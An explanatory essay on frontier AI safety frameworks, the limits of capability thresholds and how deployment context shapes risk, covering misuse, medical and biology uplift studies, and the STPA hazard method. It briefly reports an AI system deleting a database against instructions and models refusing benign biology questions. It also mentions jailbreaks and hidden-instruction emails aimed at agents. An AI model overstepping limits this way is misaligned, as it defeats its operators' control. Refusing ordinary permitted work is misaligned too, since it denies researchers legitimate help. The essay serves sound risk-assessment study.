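# How deployment context changes the risk of an AI model, and what capability thresholds miss

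## What capability thresholds test and what follows when none is reached

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models of the day, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Much of this testing happens around release, and the results largely determine which safeguards a model gets. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds, tests and promised safeguards in policies called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

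The tests examine a model rather than the products and workplaces in which people use it, which vary widely. One company may use a model to summarise news articles while another uses the same model to place orders and pay invoices. The developer ran its tests before either company started, and may know little about what they built.

### Model, system and deployment

A model is the trained network, apart from any product built on it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts successive versions as one model if their base abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. For example, a chat app and a coding assistant that can run commands may be two systems built on the same model. A deployment is a system in use in a particular setting. Its deployment context is that use and setting,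 including the users and whatever depends on the result.

The developer finishes training the model before release. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations, may build a system on it a year later, connect it to tools that did not exist when the model was tested, and open the system to the public. The model's effects in the world can then change a great deal even though its weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same.

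### From threat model to release decision

The core of a frontier safety framework is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated condition. Companies' procedures differ in the details but follow roughly the same order.

A capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause severe harm with the help of AI, and by which steps. Google DeepMind identifies the minimum abilities a model would need for each of the main foreseeable paths to such harm. It uses that minimum as the threshold and calls it a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas for harm that would be significant but not severe.

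A bare model usually performs worse than the same model with good tools and time to work, and a determined attacker will supply both. Google DeepMind's testers therefore try to add scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, call tools and retry) and extra inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). They do this to measure the systems that people are likely to build later, so the tests go partly beyond the model itself. METR lists this effort to draw out a model's full ability among the elements that frameworks share. The effort does not always succeed. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

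Developers also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss things and models improve between tests. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the danger point, but dropped the number in 2024 because it could not confidently predict, with its methods, how large the buffer needed to be.

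OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. By 1 September, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unreported flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.

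Once a model crosses a threshold, the "then" half of the commitment applies. Some safeguards protect the weights from theft or tampering, while others govern use by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse and verifying who the users are. The developer estimates the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and decides whether to release the model. At Google DeepMind, a governance body must find that risk acceptable, and a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that reviewers can assess. The company may treat its own release as adding less risk if another firm's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards.

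Anthropic has changed how firmly it commits to act when a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

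### One threshold worked through

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, roughly those that do not require inventing a new agent. An AI system reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The wording deliberately excludes advice that only a specialist could use and textbook explanations that bring nobody closer to a working weapon. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, where the concern is that AI could replace the leading expert, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

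The threat model behind the non-novel threshold includes an assumption about deployment, even though the threshold appears to measure only ability. In May 2025, explaining the safeguards for an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic wrote that the danger lay in large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's restrictions across the board, than through theft of the weights. If only a dozen vetted scientists could reach the model, this particular threat would be much smaller.

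Anthropic does not name a test score that settles the matter. The company says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide, and its staff have to weigh the evidence and argue for a conclusion. For models past the threshold, it promises to maintain or improve on what it calls ASL-3 protections (the letters stand for AI Safety Level). These include:

- classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users type and what the main model writes;
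- access controls, under which trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers;
- red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the company's own safeguards), bug bounties and threat intelligence, all aimed at finding new jailbreaks;
- security controls.

The industry-wide standard that Anthropic sets beside this plan requires a strong argument that neither use of the products nor theft of the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. The safeguards are designed for a specific threat, which limits their use against other risks. For example, a classifier built to catch questions about nerve agents offers no protection against a wrong figure in a loan decision.

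### Which harms have thresholds

The main frameworks track a short list of harms. Google DeepMind sets levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment, which it groups together. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic covers two kinds of weapons threat, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

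For harms outside their frameworks, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind points to Google's wider set of responsibility and safety practices. A company may still address a harm that its framework omits, but no capability threshold triggers a safeguard against it.

Companies also disagree about which capabilities should have thresholds, as they do with persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion when it revised its framework in April 2025, on the grounds that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz granted that much of the answer to persuasive AI has to come from society but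 did not think this excused the company. Google DeepMind has kept a manipulation threshold, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI now has risk tiers for harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May to explain how its practices correspond to new laws in California and the European Union.

These documents change often. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In late July, the newest version on Google DeepMind's list was 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further to reflect future models "and the environments in which they operate", but it doesn't seem to have published a new text by early December.

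### When a model reaches no level

If a model reaches none of the tracked or critical levels, Google DeepMind deems it to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". It reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the significant or severe scenarios the company has analysed.

The reasoning is sound for those scenarios. Each threshold marks the minimum ability that a path to harm requires, so a model below it cannot do much to help anyone along that path, regardless of who uses it or how many users it has. For example, if a model cannot help one novice past the hard steps of making a weapon, it cannot help a million novices past them either. Without some cut-off, developers would also have to make a full safety case for every minor model they released.

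Testing against capability thresholds works as long as the developer has found the important paths to harm, judged correctly what each one requires, and tested the model with tools about as good as those it will later have. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

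The harder assumption is that no future deployment will open a route to serious harm that needs less ability than the thresholds describe. The rule is safe as a general permission only if this holds, because "acceptable for deployment" doesn't limit the kind of deployment, and Google DeepMind's framework requires a look at residual risk, including the scale of the release, only for models that have reached a level. But a model far too weak to help with a cyberattack could still shut off a town's water if an operator let it control the valves and it misread a sensor. Causing this harm would take only a mistake by the model, because the operator had already given it control of the valves.

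Google DeepMind's rule covers only the risks listed in its framework, and the company says that other considerations may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires. It does not claim that a model below its capability levels is harmless in every respect, so it would be a mistake to read this narrow finding about ability as a general finding about risk.

### Expected harm

A simple formula separates the two. Expected harm is the number of uses, times the chance of a harmful failure per use, times the average harm of such a failure:

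expected harm = uses × chance of harmful failure per use × average harm per failure

Suppose a model fails harmfully once in every 100,000 uses. The figures below are invented, and the model is the same in every row.

| Deployment | Uses per month | Expected failures per month | Average harm per failure | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small office pilot | 10,000 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $100 |
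| Popular consumer app | 100 million | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Control of an industrial plant | 10,000 | 0.1 | $10 million | $1 million |

The app's expected harm is ten thousand times the pilot's, solely because the app is used more. The plant's expected harm is as high as the app's, even though it has no more uses than the pilot, because each failure does much more harm. A capability test run on the model before release would give the same result for all three.

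The calculation holds the failure rate fixed for clarity, but in practice a tool, a careless user or a good safeguard can each change it. The average loss also leaves out how often losses occur and how large each one is. The app would cause about a thousand modest losses every month, while the plant would have an accident about once every ten months and lose $10 million each time. A company or regulator could reasonably treat those as different problems.

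The formula also helps explain why thresholds suit the threats they were built for. When a single failure could kill thousands of people, almost any chance of it is too high, and a model's inability to help cause it is among the best reasons to believe that the chance is close to zero. Being below a threshold gives no similar assurance about ordinary mistakes, which every model makes at some rate. The harm these mistakes cause depends on how often people use the model and what they have connected it to.

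## Deciding which risks can be judged from the model alone

A developer that relies on capability thresholds assumes it can learn a good deal about risk by studying a model by itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged that assumption in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer, or even properly ask, a question about a model's safety without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

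### A phishing email is an ordinary email

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or installing malicious software. The message might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as honest colleagues' emails do every day. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked web page, and a criminal can request the email without showing the model either one. The model therefore lacks the information that would justify a refusal. A developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including those for marketing departments and others with an honest reason to ask.

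Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of harmful projects that rely on harmless-looking requests. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could have a model summarise real news stories accurately, then add misleading context afterwards.

Jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets a model to break its rules, is a different problem. Writing a persuasive email breaks no rule, so a model would still be useful to phishers even if its developer fixed every jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted people to red-team models as an early warning of what attackers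 will soon be able to do, and they wanted outside groups to lead that work because a developer has little incentive to discover a misuse that it cannot prevent.

The essay mainly concerns misuse, a narrower subject than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They excluded harm from relying on poor legal or medical advice, where they said it made sense to study models. They also made exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children.

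They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. In their correction, they wrote that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

A model that lacks context can still refuse, then, and the developer has to decide whether refusing everyone is worth it. Suppose that a share *p* of requests of some kind is malicious and the model cannot tell which ones. A blanket refusal makes sense if

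p × harm prevented per malicious request > (1 − p) × benefit lost per honest request

In a hypothetical example where one request in 1,000 is malicious and each honest answer is worth $1 to the user, refusing costs honest users $999 for every malicious request it stops. Refusing to write emails would prevent much less harm than that, because a phisher can easily write the message some other way. Refusing to help with a difficult step towards a pandemic virus could prevent far more, even if nearly everyone who asks is a student. The harm prevented includes only what the attacker could not have done with other tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk.

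### The case for acting on the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with several of their points but thought that some safeguards make most sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it. He thought that choosing the right place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either do not help. A law teacher made a similar objection in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the original essay. The teacher argued that people can misuse aeroplanes and medicines too, yet societies regulate the properties of both to make them safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use.

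The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor never said that training models to refuse was useless. But there are good reasons to think the model matters more than their title suggests. One reason, which underlies capability thresholds, is that if a harm requires an ability the model lacks, the developer can rule out that harm without knowing anything about its customers.

A change to the model also reaches every product built on it, including products from small companies with no security staff. Defences outside the model have to be set up many times, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, everyone now has to work out whether a realistic video is genuine.

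Mistakes also affect every product. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's legitimate question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered. This is a single anecdote, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides broader evidence of the problem. It tracks how models from ten developers respond to biology prompts written by specialists. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts until early November, when the figure rose to 57%.

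The case for judging the model itself is strongest when a developer publishes the weights. A company that keeps its weights private can tighten safeguards if a later study finds more danger than expected, as a researcher writing for METR (2026) pointed out, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has them can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The remaining protection is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and further training or better tools may change that.

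By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety if the main defences lie outside the model, although a company with a closed model can monitor queries. They and their colleagues had earlier judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It would not apply to an open model with the hacking abilities that OpenAI found in Astra in 2026.

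### Medical chatbots and their users

A model's risks can be judged from the model alone only if its test performance helps predict what happens in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) checked this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected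 600 responses from each group.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing care than the control group, who had no chatbot, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

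In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

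Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the study. The researchers also had a model play the patient, and these simulated patients did better than real people. How often they named the right conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how real users did in it.

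One reason is that an exam question presents a case that someone has already put into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Much of a doctor's skill lies in getting that history from the patient, which a test that starts from a finished case doesn't measure.

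The study used written scenarios rather than real illnesses, and its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Tests of dangerous abilities can have the same problem. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether models of that generation could help beginners do the practical work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

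The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked independently on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

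Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggested that models helped modestly. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

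Part of the apparent gap between the models' knowledge and the beginners' results came from a weakness in the models that earlier tests had missed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Another natural explanation is that beginners lacked hands-on skill, which written advice cannot easily supply. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued that information is the easy part of making a biological weapon.

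Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. However, the models are still far from reliable at this kind of work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable laboratory plan for 27% of the tasks.

Models help beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

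The medical study found the same thing, but its implications for safety depend on the risk. For misuse, a test of the model alone tends to overstate what a beginner could do with it, so a developer that relies on the test will usually be too cautious. With bad advice, the developer will not be cautious enough, because such a test overstates how much the user will benefit. A failing score in virology is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is safe in that respect, while a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that patients can rely on it.

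The user is not always the limiting factor. Experts may get more out of a model than beginners do, and the researcher writing for METR notes that other companies can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Some products also leave less for the user to do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run DNA experiments from plain-language requests. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some equipment failures, and nobody has shown that a novice could do dangerous work with it. But as users have less to do, their results will depend more on the model's ability.

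### Can a more capable model work out the context?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the models of 2024, and their argument might become much weaker if models get good enough at working out what users want and why. One reader of their essay commented that it is hard to call a model as smart as a human and also say that it cannot tell what a person is using it for.

This could well happen with honest users. A patient usually has no reason to hide a symptom, so a model that asked good questions could recover many of the missing facts. So far the evidence is mixed. *BayesBench* (2026) tested whether models could work out over several messages that a patient tends to exaggerate or play down symptoms, and found that the exchange could make the models' confidence less accurate. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), even strong models changed their advice on how urgently a patient needed care after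 medically irrelevant changes in wording. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests this is because training teaches models to continue from what is in a text and not to notice what is absent. Developers can train models to ask more questions, so this weakness may shrink.

Greater ability helps a model recognize misuse, but it helps less when the user is dishonest. A phisher can request an email without showing the model the attachment, and the model cannot deduce what the attachment contains. If the model asks what the email is for, the phisher can lie. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces and send them to different models. A more capable model would still catch some careless attackers. It could also inspect a suspicious web page if the deployer had given it internet access and the user had included the link.

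The missing facts often have to come from the system around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing an account can look at hundreds of queries together, and may have evidence from an attack that has already happened. A company can also check users before giving them access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that its specialised life-science model is available only to eligible organisations, so the model doesn't have to infer whether a user works at a real laboratory.

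### A rule for sorting risks

A developer or regulator can sort risks by taking one harm at a time and asking these questions in order:

1. Is the output harmful regardless of what anyone does with it? If so, deal with it in the model.
2. Does the harm require an ability that the model lacks, even when skilled testers give it good tools? If so, the model is safe in that respect in every deployment, at least until better tools appear.
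3. Does the model have a rare ability that could help someone cause a catastrophe, or will people rely on its advice for serious decisions? If so, assess both the model and the deployment.
4. If none of these applies, specify the deployment first, because a general test of the model will say little about the harm.

The table applies the rule to some of the cases above, along with the example of a model that controls a town's water valves.

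| Risk | Where to judge it | What to find out about the model | What to find out about the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Model | Whether it will produce them | Nothing further is needed to decide that they are harmful |
| Weapons help from a model without the ability | Model | Whether it still fails with good tools | Nothing, unless the tools improve |
| Weapons help from a model with the ability | Both | Which difficult steps it can help with | Who has access, and to what equipment |
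| Medical advice | Both | How often it is right when it has all the facts | Whether the intended users make better decisions with it |
| Phishing | Deployment | Little, since any good model can write an email | Who can send messages, how many, and what screens them |
| Control of water valves | Deployment | Little, until someone specifies the plant and its sensors | What a wrong command could do, and what would stop it |

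When a risk needs both a test of the model alone and a trial with real users, a poor result on the model test can sometimes make the trial unnecessary. If a model gives bad medical advice even with all the facts, researchers don't need to try it on patients. A good result only shows that the trial is worth running.

Assessing both also matters for the catastrophic risks that capability thresholds were designed for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on such risks and still treats the whole system as the thing to assess, much as safety engineers do with a reactor. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a human-caused outbreak only twice as high if a repeat of the novice trial found that models made people five times as successful.

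A developer can also apply the rule to different requests within one field. SecureBio sorts its biology prompts into three groups: a small set of extremely dangerous topics that it thinks models should restrict, risky topics that it thinks should be open to verified researchers, and ordinary biology that it thinks should be open to everyone. The risky topics are the only group where the right answer depends on who is asking.

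Developers cannot always get the facts about deployment that the rule calls for. A company with a closed model may not know what its customers have built, which is one of the practical objections to basing safeguards on deployment. A company that publishes its weights cannot know who will use them or how. It has to use the model alone to judge any risk that would normally need both assessments, and it should assume that some users will be skilled, well equipped and malicious.

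## Describing a deployment before assessing it

When a risk depends on the deployment, an assessor needs a description of that deployment before estimating the risk. Nobody can quantify the expected harm from "a chatbot" in general, because the harm depends on who uses the system, what it can do and what people do with its output.

Imagine one model, with exactly the same weights, in three deployments:

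- A company gives 200 office staff a tool that drafts letters and reports.
- A consumer app offers an artificial companion, and 50 million people chat with it every week.
- A water utility uses an agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to change the settings of its pumps.

Suppose that the model reached no capability threshold in its tests before release.

### Context, affordances and permissions

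Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a practical way to describe a deployment. They were concerned with loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Setting a capability threshold for loss of control is hard because researchers disagree about which abilities would make it possible, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things outside the model that people can already change.

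A description of a deployment includes its context, meaning both the use and the setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. An affordance is a way of acting on the world that the setting gives the system, such as internet access. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance. For example, a system may be able to open and read a social media site but not have permission to publish posts.

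To describe the context, the assessor first decides whether it is high-stakes. In a high-stakes context, a malfunction could have severe effects, and features such as complexity or a lack of time to respond make the malfunction likely to spread. Stix and colleagues suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. Whether or not the context is high-stakes, the assessor then looks at how a failure could spread through connected systems. Stix and colleagues would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

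The assessor asks whether the task needs each affordance, then considers every action it would make possible and what could go wrong. The assessor grants only the minimum permissions the task needs, a rule known in computer security as least privilege, and weighs the benefit of any further permission against the loss of human oversight. The assessor should also consider whether a more advanced system could persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more affordances or permissions.

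Stix and colleagues consider a system that manages someone's email. The proposed affordances are the email account, the calendar, the internet and the user's files. The proposed permissions are to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. The system doesn't need the internet to answer emails. It also doesn't need permission to delete them, because it can archive old messages instead, and the user can recover those.

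The remaining access can also be narrowed. The system could see when the user is busy but not appointment details, attach files only from a folder the user fills, or need the user's approval before sending anything. These limits make the system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to loosen them as models improve. The example also leaves out attackers, such as someone who sends the system an email containing hidden instructions.

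The framework is not meant to describe every deployment. Stix and colleagues set aside smaller harms, such as when an AI system deleted a database against instructions, and their steps do not include counting users. An assessor who followed only these steps would mark the pump agent as high-stakes but probably not the companion, which has few tools and controls no equipment.

### Reach, users and attackers

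In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union had already named some of the missing factors in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They suggested judging the risk of frontier AI by its capabilities, limitations and tendencies, safeguards, foreseeable uses and misuses, reach, and deployment contexts, including any broader system that the model may become part of. However, they wrote only that assessors "may" consider these factors, and they did not explain how to measure any of them.

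The EU has a much more detailed list in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

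That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale risks that come from the most advanced models. An appendix lists possible sources of these risks. It has 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies, such as making things up) and 13 affordances and other factors. Several of the 13 belong in any description of a deployment:

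- the tools, computing power and physical systems that the model has access to;
- how closely people oversee it;
- how many businesses and individuals use it;
- how many people might misuse it, and how able and motivated they are;
- how vulnerable the surrounding social or natural environment is;
- which other AI systems it interacts with;
- whether people use it for things it is not suited to.

Other entries, such as weak protection against theft of the model, concern the developer more than the deployment. The Code has no separate entry for permissions. Stix and colleagues' distinction is worth keeping, because a utility can let an agent see the pump settings without letting it change them.

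The list includes the number of users partly because of the AI Act, the law behind the Code. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

Companies that follow the Code's safety chapter must report how they expect people to use a model and explain their assumptions about the systems it will become part of. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They have to take this information into account, but the Code generally tells them to define their risk tiers by capability and lets them decide whether to add other criteria. Companies' own frameworks have a similar emphasis. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many thresholds for cyberattacks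 rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios. A detailed description of a deployment could therefore have little effect on a company's thresholds.

### The conditions under which a system is safe

Safety engineers use the description of a deployment to set the limits of their safety claims. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the testing of frontier models with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a company that makes self-driving cars defines an operational design domain, which includes road layout, speed limits and weather. In its safety case, the company argues only that the car is acceptably safe within that domain. If the domain excludes snow, the safety case doesn't cover driving in snow.

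McDermid and colleagues illustrate the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

An AI deployment can have an operating domain too. The drafting tool's domain might be routine letters and reports in English that an employee reads before sending. The pump agent's might be normal demand, working sensors and an operator on duty. Somebody should be able to check each condition. "Normal demand" is too vague to check, but "a flow of 100 to 300 litres a second" would let the utility set an alarm and return control to the operator when the flow leaves that range.

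The companion's domain is much harder to define. Its users may raise any subject at any hour, and a domain that excluded illness or grief would rule out much of what they want to talk about. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance. That assumption works for a reactor but poorly suits a language model in an open-ended setting. The model can also fail in ways that hide the error. An assessor should record the companion's domain as open, because a narrow definition would make the deployment look safer than it is.

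McDermid and colleagues also describe a newer concern in car safety, that a system can be unsafe even when it works exactly as intended. If the deployer designed the companion to maximise time in the app, it could work as designed and still harm a user by keeping them up all night.

### From losses to unsafe control actions

An operating domain sets out the expected conditions, but things can still go wrong within them. McDermid and colleagues describe two standard ways to look for these problems. Fault tree analysis starts with a known hazard and works back to its causes. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the ways each part can fail and works forward to the effects. Both suit machines that break, but an agent may do the wrong thing while every part is working.

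System-theoretic hazard analysis treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not anything has broken. The best-known version is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. It has four steps, which might go as follows for the pump agent:

1. Define the losses and the hazards that lead to them. The utility wants to prevent illness, interruptions to the supply and damage to its pipes. One hazard is low pressure, which can let dirty groundwater in through leaks. Another is high pressure, which can burst a pipe.
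2. Draw the control structure. The agent reads the sensors and sends instructions to a pump controller, which runs the pumps. An operator watches the agent and can override it, and a manager sets the agent's targets.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each instruction the agent can give and looks for circumstances in which giving it, or failing to give it, would create a hazard.
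4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might slow a pump because a sensor is stuck on an old reading, or because its instructions mention saving electricity but not keeping up the pressure. The controller might also fail to carry out a correct instruction.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways an instruction can be unsafe. The table shows how each applies to the instruction to slow the main pump.

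| What goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the instruction when it should not | It slows the pump during the morning peak | Low pressure |
| The agent does not give it when it should | It leaves the pump at full speed after a valve closes | High pressure |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It slows the pump before the standby pump has started | Low pressure |
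| The instruction lasts too long or ends too soon | It keeps slowing the pump after the pressure has reached its target | Low pressure |

The analyst then turns the unsafe actions into requirements. For example, the pump controller should refuse any setting that would lower the pressure below a fixed minimum. This requirement protects the town even if nobody can explain why the model made a mistake.

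STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the assessor must estimate the chance of failure another way. It also requires good knowledge of the utility, which the model's developer is unlikely to have. For the companion, the control structure would be very simple, because the system has little information about users beyond what they type and no operator is watching. An analyst who drew it would at least see that nobody can step in when a conversation goes badly.

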